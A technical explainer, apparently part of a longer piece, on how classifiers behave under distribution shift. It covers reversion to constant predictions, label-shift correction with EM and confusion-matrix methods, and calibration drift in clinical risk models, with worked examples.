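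Even if the margin points have the same class mix as the training data, the size of the bias may not match the optimal constant solution (OCS). For the exponential loss, the OCS is half the log-odds of the prior, which is −1.10 for 10% positives and −2.30 for 1%. The average margin-point label would change only from −0.80 to −0.98. The theory therefore plausibly explains which class the network favours by default, under a condition that may fail, but it doesn't explain the exact class frequencies.

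### Why equal classes make the test inconclusive

If all classes are equally common in training, the OCS is the uniform distribution. Predictions also approach the uniform distribution when all logits shrink toward zero, whatever the network has learned about class frequencies. The KL divergence between the prediction and the OCS can't show whether the network is using learned class frequencies or its logits are just shrinking. With K equally common classes, this divergence is log K minus the entropy of the prediction, so it only measures how uncertain the prediction is.

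Kang and colleagues acknowledge that smaller outputs could explain their cross-entropy results. They respond with results from networks trained with Gaussian likelihood. Suppose training ages have a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 20, and a network predicts 40 with a standard deviation of 5 for a clear photograph. If its outputs shrank towards zero, both numbers would fall. Reversion to the optimal constant solution (OCS) would instead raise the standard deviation towards 20. In their experiments, the predicted standard deviation increased as inputs became less like the training data.

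The strength of this reply depends on how the network represents the standard deviation. Kang and colleagues describe the outputs as the mean and standard deviation, but networks often output the logarithm of the standard deviation to keep it positive. With the logarithm, if the labels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an output of zero is exactly the optimal constant solution (OCS), so shrinking outputs would again look like reversion to the OCS.

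The squared-error networks predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the predictions moved towards the OCS, which is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, whereas smaller outputs would have moved them all towards zero. This is good evidence that networks can store a default in their constants, but it doesn't show whether classifiers trained with cross-entropy store unequal class frequencies in the same way.

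Amazon ratings are not a clean test of this, although product reviewers rarely use all ratings equally often. Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the shifted test set, to make the shift larger, and misclassified examples tend to have lower confidence even without any shift. Suppose a calibrated classifier is 95% confident on half of its inputs and 60% confident on the rest. Its average confidence is 77.5% overall but only 64% on the inputs it gets wrong. Selecting errors could therefore move predictions towards the OCS even if the reviews came from the same users as the training data.

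### What unequal classes would add

A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same kinds of images, once with equal numbers of images in classes A and B and once with, say, 90% in class A, and then compare the two versions' predictions on the same unfamiliar images. If predictions revert to the training class prior, the average probability of class A should approach 90% for the network trained on unequal classes and 50% for the other. If all the logits shrink towards zero, including the contribution from the biases, the average should approach 50% for both.

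The experiment would have to report the predictions themselves as well as their distance from the OCS, as the following KL divergences show.

| Probabilities for classes A and B | KL divergence to an OCS of 50% and 50% | KL divergence to an OCS of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 100%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0%, 100% | 0.69 | 2.30 |

When one class is more common than the other, a network that is certain of the common class is closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) than one that gives both classes equal probability. A falling distance to the OCS could therefore mean that the network has become overconfident in the common class.

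Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) make a similar comparison for a different purpose in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They ran two ResNet-18 classifiers on 300,000 images unrelated to the training data and counted how often each class was the most probable. One classifier was trained on the standard, balanced CIFAR-10, and the other on a long-tailed version in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The training shares in the table assume that the long-tailed version was built in the usual way, with classes getting steadily rarer in the order listed.

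| Class | Long-tailed training share | Predictions after balanced training | Predictions after long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 40% | 12% | 25% |
| Automobile, bird, cat and deer | 53% | 38% | 55% |
| Dog, frog, horse, ship and truck | 7% | 51% | 20% |

The class frequencies affected predictions on unrelated images. However, the long-tailed network chose "airplane" for only a quarter of the 300,000 images, when it would have chosen it for all of them if every prediction had equalled the OCS. It chose "cat" about as often, though cats made up only around 9% of its training images. The balanced network also chose "cat" for 20% of the images and "deer" for less than 4%, so unfamiliar images can contain features that favour particular classes. These counts can't show whether the logits became smaller, because shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change which class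 is most probable.

*On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that predictions were spread much less evenly across classes on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and that the unevenness varied greatly with the source of the unfamiliar data. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that when networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 mistook unfamiliar images for familiar ones, they tended to assign them to common classes. But the methods it examined include Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images, so this result does not isolate the effect of cross-entropy.

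Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs assume that such an input is equally likely to fall into every class. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this assumption fails when the training classes are unequal. In the paper's experiments, detection improved when the class prior replaced the equal probabilities, or when scores were adjusted by how similar a prediction is to the prior. This fits the idea that predictions for unfamiliar inputs often resemble the class prior, but detection can improve even if the average prediction doesn't match it.

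### Adversarial images and noisy faces

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. In one, they made small changes to MNIST images with the fast gradient sign method, which adjusts each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The simple classifier could distinguish these adversarial images from ordinary ones, but the network's predictions for them were farther from the OCS. The adversarial images also had larger features throughout the network. Kang and colleagues suggest that the adjustments align features more closely with the weights, the reverse of what usually happens with unfamiliar inputs.

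The other case involved a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the OCS, as expected. Impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values, moved the predictions away from the OCS and increased the size of the network's features. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

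If they are right, how unfamiliar an image is matters less than whether it contains features the network has learned to use. Blurring removes fine texture, while noise adds it. In images from an unfamiliar scanner, low contrast might remove the signs of disease and bring a medical classifier's predictions closer to the prior, whereas an artefact that resembles a lesion might produce a confident diagnosis. A developer can't tell which will happen from the out-of-distribution score alone.

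### When networks revert and when they become confident

The theorem and the experiments are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Scaling an input by α makes its features longer without reducing their alignment with the weights in the last region. The shifts that Kang and colleagues studied mostly kept inputs within the normal pixel range but made their features align less with the weights. Their theoretical analysis uses ReLU networks without biases, for which f(αx) = αf(x). The output of such a network would grow without limit if the inputs could, but the analysis restricts inputs to a length of at most 1.

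Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) write in *Exactness at Inference* that predictions diverge in regression networks with unbounded outputs, no normalisation layers and few input variables. They say predictions converge towards a constant in networks with high-dimensional inputs, where normalisation keeps features bounded and softmax keeps outputs between 0 and 1.

Small networks trained on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3 illustrate divergence. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues along a straight line. Networks with GELU, a smoother function common in language models, also grew without limit in both directions in 14 of 15 cases. The exception, a poorly fitted network, returned to its output bias on one side. A network with bounded sigmoid units levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is only 9 at the edge of the training range. A bounded network can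 therefore approach a constant other than the OCS.

Rocha and colleagues argue for this division without testing it on classifiers, and the division doesn't fully account for the theorem. Softmax prevents probabilities from exceeding 100%, but the logits can still grow without limit, and their growth makes ReLU classifiers so confident. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this growth, since after training it only multiplies and shifts features by fixed amounts. Layer normalisation can prevent it because it rescales each input's features separately. Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks with and without normalisation, so the length and alignment of the features seem a better guide than the type of output or normalisation.

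Rocha and colleagues also point out that a constant prediction is no more correct than a diverging one when neither follows the process that generated the data. They consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible average looks less suspicious than an extreme value. In the disease example, a network might give every patient from a new hospital a risk near 10%, and staff could easily find this reassuring even though the network has failed to use the scans.

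### Guessing or abstaining by default

If predictions revert to the OCS, the choice of loss determines what the network does by default. Kang and colleagues tested this with selective classification, in which a system may abstain instead of choosing a class. They used the same rewards as before (1 for a correct choice, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), so choosing a class was worthwhile only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right.

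Experiments on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets compared three systems. The first used a network trained with squared error to predict the reward for each decision, and took the decision with the highest predicted reward. The second was a standard cross-entropy classifier that chose the most probable class. It did not learn to abstain, because abstaining was never the correct label in training. The third, an "oracle" system, also used a cross-entropy classifier, but applied temperature scaling fitted to the shifted test data and abstained when confidence fell below the best threshold.

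The standard classifier, the reward-predicting system and the oracle earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift increased, the reward-predicting system abstained more often, while the standard classifier kept guessing and lost many more points. The reward-predicting system's rewards were much closer to the oracle's than to the classifier's.

The comparison shows the effect of the default, but a classifier trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error could behave the same way. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 80%, it would also abstain when its predictions reverted to 10% for each of ten classes. The standard classifier in the experiment had no such rule. Kang and colleagues don't claim that reward prediction is the best method for selective classification, and they expect existing methods to do better.

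The default also depends on the class frequencies. If 90% of patients are healthy, always choosing "healthy" earns an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, compared with 0 for abstaining. A reward-predicting network that reverted to its OCS would therefore label unfamiliar scans healthy. To make it abstain by default, the developer would have to set the penalty for a wrong choice above 9 points.

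## What happens when class frequencies change, and how to correct for it

Under label shift, the inputs within each class look the same as in training, but the class frequencies the model learned are out of date. A short formula gives the resulting error in a calibrated model's mean prediction. If the new frequencies are known, a simple correction removes the error without retraining.

### How far the mean prediction lags

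Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so a fixed model's average prediction for ill patients stays the same, and so does its average for healthy ones. Only the mix of the two groups changes. If the share of ill patients goes from π to π′, then

new mean prediction = π′ × mean among the ill + (1 − π′) × mean among the healthy

For a model that is calibrated on its source data, meaning data from the original population, the two averages are π + (1 − π)R² and π(1 − R²), where R² is the share of label variance that the predictions explain. Substituting them gives

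new mean prediction = π + R² × (π′ − π)

The mean prediction therefore moves only a fraction R² of the way to the new class frequency. The remaining gap, (1 − R²) × (π′ − π), is the class-prior drift. The table applies the formula to the two medical tests, which have R² values of 0.313 and 0.0036 when 10% of patients are ill.

| New share of ill patients | Mean prediction, strong test | Mean prediction, weak test |
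|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| 10% (no change) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 10.1% |

When half of the patients are ill, the strong test's mean prediction is 27.5 percentage points too low, and the weak test's is 39.9 points too low. The same formula applies to a model trained on rebalanced classes, but the error is in the opposite direction. If the model is miscalibrated on its source data, its mean prediction on that data replaces the first π, and the discrimination slope (the difference between the mean predictions for the two classes) replaces R².

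Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. Lipton et al. suspect the true share is higher, because a model with an outdated prior should underestimate pneumonia when it is uncertain. If 5% were the mean prediction and R² were 0.5, the true share would be 0.1% + (5% − 0.1%)/0.5, or 9.9%.

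Every prediction is wrong by the same amount in log-odds. Only the prior term in Bayes' rule changes, so going from 10% to 50% adds 2.20 to every patient's correct log-odds. The strong test's old predictions have a cross-entropy of 0.717 in the new population, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for everybody.

Because the error is constant, label shift changes the calibration intercept but not the calibration slope, which relates the true log-odds to the predicted ones. The AUC doesn't change either, since it depends only on how predictions are distributed within each class. These properties help show whether label shift can explain drift measured in real data.

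### Drift in hospital data

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury. They fitted the models to admissions from 2003 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients about equally well but increasingly overpredicted risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, while AUC stayed around 0.75.

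Label shift would be expected to produce this kind of overprediction. If R² was 0.1, a calibrated model's mean prediction would have fallen only from 7.7% to 7.55%, leaving it 1.35 points too high. Davis and colleagues found that growing overprediction was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury.

However, patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. If these factors raise the risk of kidney injury, pure label shift should have made them less common as injuries declined. Label shift also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. If R² was between 0 and 0.2, a plausible range at this AUC, label shift alone would have caused 1.2 to 1.5 points of drift in every model that started out calibrated. Davis and colleagues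 link these differences to changes in how the predictors were associated with kidney injury.

The direction of causation is another reason for doubt. When the features influence a later outcome instead of resulting from the patient's condition, Flores and colleagues recommend other methods, such as survival analysis. These models fit that description because age and medication at admission affect the chance of a later kidney injury.

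*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) used a similar design to predict death within 30 days, with models developed on 2006 admissions and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis covering both outcomes, links increasing overprediction to falling event rates. It also attributes part of the drift in the mortality models to a changing mix of patients. The random forest, the neural network and one penalised regression were less susceptible to that change.

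For EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, label shift can be ruled out as the only cause. Van Calster and colleagues report results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Mean predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |

Under label shift, if a model gives higher average risks to patients who die than to those who survive, its mean prediction must rise or fall with the death rate. Here the mean prediction rose by 2 points while the death rate fell by 1.3. Patients were older than before and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which would raise their predicted risks. Better surgery and aftercare could have lowered the actual risk for patients with the same records.

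The calibration slope provides another check. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model at a second hospital, where its AUC was close to 0.90. Only 0.613 events occurred for every event the model predicted, which a lower class frequency could explain. But the calibration slope was 0.304, so unless it was already this low in the original population, the second hospital's patients must also have differed in something other than class frequency.

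Drift doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration shifted in models of delirium and sepsis without changing the models' estimated clinical usefulness. A patient whose predicted risk changes from 3% to 5% gets the same treatment if the threshold is 20%.

### Medical images with controlled class frequencies

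Experiments can isolate label shift by changing only the class frequencies. Godau and colleagues did this for 30 medical image classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They selected subsets of the test images in which the most common class was one to ten times as frequent as the rarest, then measured calibration error at each ratio.

Ignoring the difference in frequencies led to serious miscalibration, and temperature scaling, which can't add a constant to the log-odds, did not fix this. Suppose a two-class model has an R² of 0.5 on balanced data. If one class then becomes ten times as common as the other, the rarer class makes up 9.1% of the data, but the model's mean predicted probability for it is 29.5%.

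Their solution also fits a bias for each class and weights the calibration examples to match the new class frequencies. The biases make the weighted mean prediction equal the new frequencies. The method needs an estimate of the new frequencies but no new labelled images.

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) extends this work. It reports that class frequencies can be estimated accurately from data across the 30 tasks, and that decision thresholds and performance measures become unreliable when developers ignore the shift.

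Godau and colleagues created the shift by selecting images, so the distribution of inputs within each class stayed the same. Their experiments show the effect of label shift clearly, but they don't measure how often this holds across real hospitals. A hospital with a different prevalence may also have different scanners or patients at a different stage of disease.

### Correcting the predictions

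If the new class prior is known, each class probability can be multiplied by the ratio of its new prior to its old one. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one again:

corrected p_k = r_k p_k / (r_1 p_1 + … + r_K p_K), where r_k = new prior of class k / old prior of class k

When the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 50%, the factor is 5 for illness and 0.556 for health. After a positive result on the strong test, multiplying the probabilities of illness (47.1%) and health (52.9%) by these factors gives 2.35 and 0.29. Dividing 2.35 by the total gives a corrected probability of illness of 88.9%. After a negative result, the same steps raise the probability of illness from 2.4% to 18.2%.

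The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing each predicted class probability by the class's old prior leaves a number proportional to the likelihood of the input in that class. Multiplying by the new prior and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the new probabilities. This doesn't work for a class that was absent from the training data, because its old prior is zero. If the developer rebalanced or weighted the classes, the old prior must be the one implied by the altered training objective.

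With two classes, the correction keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve AUC, but it can greatly improve decisions at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected model labels everybody healthy and is right for half of the new patients. After correction, it labels patients with a positive result as ill and is right 85% of the time. The correction also lowers cross-entropy from 0.717 to 0.418. With more than two classes, the correction can change both the most probable class and how inputs rank for a given class.

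The estimate of the new prior does not have to be perfect. If a developer assumes that 40% of patients are ill when the true share is 50%, the corrected risks are 84.2% and 12.9% instead of 88.9% and 18.2%. These estimates are still much closer to the true risks than the original predictions were.

In a network, the correction adds log(new prior / old prior) to each class's logit before softmax, a form of logit adjustment. To treat all classes as equally common, a developer can subtract the log of each class's training prior from its logit.

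Developers can also apply logit adjustment during training by adding the log of the training class prior to the logits when they calculate the cross-entropy, and leaving it out when they make predictions. When the cross-entropy over the training population is at its minimum, the adjusted logits give the true class probabilities in that population. The network's own logits therefore contain only the log-likelihoods, plus a constant shared by all classes. Softmax turns them into predictions for equally common classes, and adding the log of another prior first gives predictions for a population with those class frequencies. This assumes that the network reaches the population minimum, which a network that has memorised its training labels does not.

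### Expectation-maximisation

Usually nobody knows the new class frequencies, because the new patients have no confirmed diagnoses yet. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that estimates the frequencies from the model's predictions. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe the steps:

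1. Start with the old class prior as the estimate of the new one.
2. Correct the prediction for every new input, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected predictions and take the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The table follows the strong test in a large population in which half of the patients are ill, so 45% have a positive result.

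| Round | Estimated share of ill patients | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 47.1% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 69.9% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 34.8% | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 42.3% | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 87.3% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 88.1% | 17.1% |
| Limit | 50.0% | 88.9% | 18.2% |

The first round produces the lagging mean prediction of 22.5%. Every later round applies the lag formula again with the current estimate as the old prior, which moves the estimate towards the true frequency by R² times the remaining distance. R² is recalculated for each new estimate. For the strong test, R² rises from 0.313 to almost 0.5, so each round eventually removes almost half of the remaining error.

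For the weak test, R² never exceeds 0.01. The first round raises the estimate by 0.14 percentage points, and the estimate takes more than 400 rounds to reach 49%. If the developer stops the algorithm once the estimate changes by less than 0.1 points per round, the final estimate is about 40%. A constant model has an R² of zero, so its estimate stays at the old prior.

EM searches for the class frequencies that make the new inputs most probable. If q_k is the candidate frequency of class k, π_k its old prior and p_k(x) the model's original prediction for input x, the quantity to maximise is

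the sum over new inputs of log(q_1 p_1(x)/π_1 + … + q_K p_K(x)/π_K)

It requires only the predictions, so image size doesn't affect the amount of computation. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave, so it has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. EM therefore converges to the best value, and standard convex optimisers can replace EM.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

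The method of Lipton and colleagues, called black box shift estimation, instead uses the model's error rates on labelled data from the original population. The sensitivity and specificity of a fixed classifier stay the same under label shift. With the strong test, the share of positive results in a new population must therefore be

share of positive results = 0.8 × share of ill patients + 0.1 × share of healthy patients

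If 45% of the new patients test positive, the share of ill patients is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 50%.

For more classes, the method solves a system of linear equations:

1. On labelled data that were held out from training, calculate the confusion matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of all examples that the model assigns to class i and that truly belong to class j.
2. On the new data, calculate the share of examples that the model assigns to each class, and collect these shares in a list μ.
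3. Solve C × w = μ. The solution w contains the ratio of new prior to old prior for every class.

For the strong test, C has rows (0.08, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.81), and μ is (0.45, 0.55). The solution is (5, 0.556), the same two factors used in the correction. Lipton and colleagues use these ratios to retrain the classifier with weighted examples, but the ratios can also correct the existing predictions.

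Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true class frequencies as both datasets grow, even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated. They assume that the confusion matrix is invertible and that the original data include every class found in the new population. They also derive a test for label shift. If the label-shift assumption holds, a change in the distribution of predicted classes means that the class frequencies have changed.

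At a cut-off of 50%, neither test ever leads to a prediction of illness, so the first row of the matrix contains only zeros and the matrix has no inverse. Lowering the cut-off restores the difference between positive and negative results with either test. Lipton and colleagues also suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of the predicted classes. With two classes and a calibrated model, this means solving the lag formula for the new prior:

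new prior = old prior + (new mean prediction − old prior) / R²

For the strong test, 10% + 12.5%/0.313 gives 50%.

Inverting a nearly singular matrix greatly magnifies errors. If the observed share of positive results is one point too high, the estimated share of ill patients is 1.4 points too high for the strong test and 10 points too high for the weak one. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out that errors in the matrix have a similar effect. For example, overestimating the weak test's sensitivity by two points lowers the estimated share of ill patients from 50% to 41.7%. Lipton and colleagues' error bound, which covers any number of classes, also grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix approaches zero.

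Even when the matrix is known exactly, random variation in who falls ill or tests positive limits the estimate's precision. The table gives the standard error of the estimate for 1,000 unlabelled patients when the true share of ill patients is 50%.

| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the share of positive results | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error of the estimated share of ill patients | 2.2 points | 15.8 points |
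| Randomly chosen labelled patients needed for the same precision | 495 | 10 |

Diagnosing ten random patients therefore gives as much information about the prevalence as running the weak test on 1,000. In both columns, the equivalent number of labelled patients is 1,000 times the R² of the corrected predictions in the new population. So weakly informative predictions lag the most and are also the hardest to correct without labels.

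### Why calibration comes first

EM treats the model's probabilities as correct, so overconfidence can lead it to estimate a shift where none exists. Suppose a model doubles the log-odds from the strong test. Its predicted risks in the original population are then 44.1% after a positive result and 0.06% after a negative one, with a mean of 7.6%. If EM starts from the true prior of 10%, it converges to 3.5%, although the prior has not changed. In the population where half of the patients are ill, it converges to 36%.

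Dividing the logits by two would fix this model, but temperature scaling is not always enough. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left a systematic difference between the mean prediction and the class frequencies, even on new examples from the original distribution. They therefore added a bias for each class, which makes the mean prediction match the label frequencies in the calibration data. They call this method bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling.

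Their complete procedure first calibrates the model on held-out data. It then takes the average calibrated prediction on those data as the old prior, runs EM on the new data and corrects the predictions. Using the average prediction instead of the label frequency ensures that EM finds no shift when there is none. For the overconfident model in the example, EM would return 7.6%, the same as the assumed old prior, so the predictions would remain unchanged and overconfident.

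Alexandari and colleagues compared this procedure with black box shift estimation and a regularised version of the latter, which penalises large differences between the new and old priors. They tested the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographs used to detect diabetic eye disease. EM gave the best results when the calibration method included class biases. Without them, using the label frequency as the old prior led to poor estimates, and the correction sometimes made predictions worse.

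Confusion-matrix methods can estimate the new class frequencies even if the model is uncalibrated, but multiplying the model's predictions by the correct ratios still doesn't produce correct probabilities. For the overconfident version of the strong test, using the true ratios raises the predicted risk after a negative result from 0.06% to 0.55%, while the actual risk is 18.2%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg et al., 2020) examines why EM does worse than the confusion-matrix method when the classifier hasn't been calibrated first. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, both methods match the distribution of predictions in the new data to a mixture of each class's prediction distribution. The confusion matrix supplies its own calibration, whereas EM needs a separate calibration step. For EM to find the true frequencies, the entire list of class probabilities must be calibrated.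 Confidence calibration isn't enough, because it covers only the most likely class and EM averages the probabilities of all classes.

However, EM only requires each prediction to match the true class frequencies among patients who receive that prediction, not the true probability for each individual patient. This is enough because, if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of predictions within each class, and EM can treat the prediction itself as the input. The weak test meets this requirement even though it leaves out almost everything that distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones.

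### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose LEIP, a method that requires less calibration than EM. It first counts the predicted labels of the new inputs that the model classifies most confidently. It then goes through the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it corrects the prediction using the current label counts, then adds the most probable label to the counts. A final pass corrects all predictions with the resulting class frequencies.

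Because LEIP uses only the most probable label, the other probabilities need not be exact. Zhang and colleagues report that LEIP consistently outperformed EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with several calibration methods and degrees of shift. The method assumes that the classifier is fairly accurate and confident on most inputs, which suits these datasets. It would fail with either of the medical tests. At the original prior, "healthy" is the most probable label for every patient, so LEIP's estimate of the frequency of illness would start at zero and stay there. EM and a confusion matrix based on test results would recover the true 50%.

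*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) extends EM by placing a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class frequencies. The distribution's parameters act like extra examples added to each class. If they add ten examples to each of two classes, they have as much influence as the data when there are 20 new patients, but very little when there are 1,000. The method learns these parameters together with the class frequencies, so the developer does not have to set them by hand.

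Researchers trained classifiers on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then tested them on data with other unequal class frequencies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their estimates and the true frequencies was up to 40% lower than with the best existing methods. An online version, which updates the estimate after each new input instead of reprocessing the whole dataset, achieved reductions of up to 12%. Faster adaptation makes the estimates less precise. A hospital trying to detect an outbreak within days would have to accept more random variation than one tracking a gradual change over years.

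These improvements apply to the estimate of the class frequencies, but both the estimate and the correction still depend on the distribution of inputs within each class staying the same.

### When the inputs within a class change too

If this assumption is false, the correction can fail badly, as the two scenarios below show for the strong test. In the first, the share of ill patients stays at 10%, but new equipment produces more false positives, so specificity falls from 90% to 70%. In the second, the share of ill patients rises to 50%, but many cases are mild, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. In both cases, the developer knows only the old error rates and the share of positive results in the new population.

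| | More false positives | More ill patients, many with mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who test positive | 35% | 30% |
| Actual share of ill patients | 10% | 50% |
| Estimated share of ill patients | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| Risk after a positive result: original, corrected, true | 47.1%, 81.6%, 22.9% | 47.1%, 76.2%, 83.3% |
| Risk after a negative result: original, corrected, true | 2.4%, 11.0%, 3.1% | 2.4%, 8.2%, 35.7% |

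In the first scenario, the correction makes all of the predictions worse because it treats false positives as evidence of an outbreak. The mean prediction rises from 18% to 35.7%, although only 10% of patients are ill. In the second scenario, the corrected risks are closer to the truth than the original ones, but patients with a negative result still have more than four times their predicted risk. Even if the true prevalence were known, the corrected risks would be 88.9% after a positive result and 18.2% after a negative one, while the true risks are 83.3% and 35.7%.

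A kidney-injury model in Taiwan provides a real example. *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients* tested the same neural network at four hospitals, where the prevalence ranged from 24.9% to 67.2%. These are the results at the hospitals with the lowest and highest prevalence:

| | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Share with kidney injury | 24.9% | 67.2% |
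| Sensitivity | 75.8% | 54.7% |
| Specificity | 81.7% | 82.3% |
| AUC | 0.865 | 0.760 |

Under label shift, the last three rows would be the same in both columns, apart from random variation. A different cut-off could change sensitivity and specificity, but not AUC. Estimating the second hospital's prevalence from the first hospital's error rates would give about 42%, but the actual prevalence is 67.2%. The correction would therefore move the predictions in the right direction but leave much of the drift uncorrected.

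Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label-shift assumption is wrong. Under label shift, predictions in the new population follow a mixture of the old distributions for ill and healthy patients, so the assumption fails if no mixture fits. If a single yes-or-no test is positive for 10% of healthy patients and 80% of ill ones, any share of positive results between those rates fits some mixture, and the check can't detect a failure. A model that predicts many different risks allows a stricter check, though a change within the classes could still look like a change in their frequencies.

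Labels from the new population provide a more direct check. In the scenario with more false positives, diagnosing 200 random patients would give a prevalence close to 10%, with a standard error of about 2 points, which would be enough to reject the estimate of 35.7%. Checking the predictions at each level of risk takes more data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend validating a model locally before a hospital uses it, and cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At a prevalence of 10%, that means diagnosing 1,000 to 2,000 patients.

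## How calibration changes when the inputs change

Covariate shift changes how common each input is but not the probability of each label given the input. A model that predicts the true probability for every input therefore remains calibrated under any new mix of inputs. A model that was perfectly calibrated on the source data can still lose its calibration if its predictions are right only on average over a group of different inputs and the mix within that group changes.

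### Right for every input or only on average

Suppose a population has two equally large groups of patients. In group A, 70% are ill, and in group B, 30%. A coarse model ignores the difference and gives everybody a 50% risk, while a precise model predicts 70% for group A and 30% for group B. Both are perfectly calibrated in this population. At a new hospital, group A makes up 80% of patients, so 62% of patients are ill (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%).

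| | Coarse model | Precise model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for groups A and B | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% |
| Mean prediction in the original population (50% ill) | 50% | 50% |
| Mean prediction at the new hospital (62% ill) | 50% | 62% |
| Class-prior drift | 12 points | 0 |

Prior correction would not properly fix the coarse model's drift, even though the drift looks like the effect of label shift. Correcting to the new class frequency would set everyone's predicted risk to 62%, which is still 8 points too low for group A and 32 points too high for group B. The same correction would miscalibrate the precise model, raising its correct predictions to 79% and 41%.

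The size of the drift depends on how the model's errors relate to the shift. Let w(x) be the density ratio, the number of times as common input x is in the new population as in the original one. It is 1.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. If y is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and p(x) is the predicted risk, then

share ill − mean prediction in the new population = average of w(x) × (y − p(x)) over the original population

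For the coarse model, the errors average +0.2 in group A and −0.2 in group B, so the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.12. The right-hand side is zero when the errors are unrelated to the density ratio.

Cross-entropy training guarantees that the mean prediction stays correct only for certain shifts. At an unpenalised minimum, the training errors average zero, and so do their products with any last-layer feature. The guarantee therefore covers shifts whose density ratio is a weighted sum of those features and a constant. It is exact only for reweightings of the training set.

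Even a model that uses every relevant input can give the wrong average prediction on new inputs if its functional form doesn't match the true relationship. In the staircase example of Błasiok and colleagues, a logistic regression's predictions correctly average 50% over all inputs. If the new inputs all lie between 0 and 1, its predictions average 67%, although only half of those examples are positive.

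### Calibration within many groups

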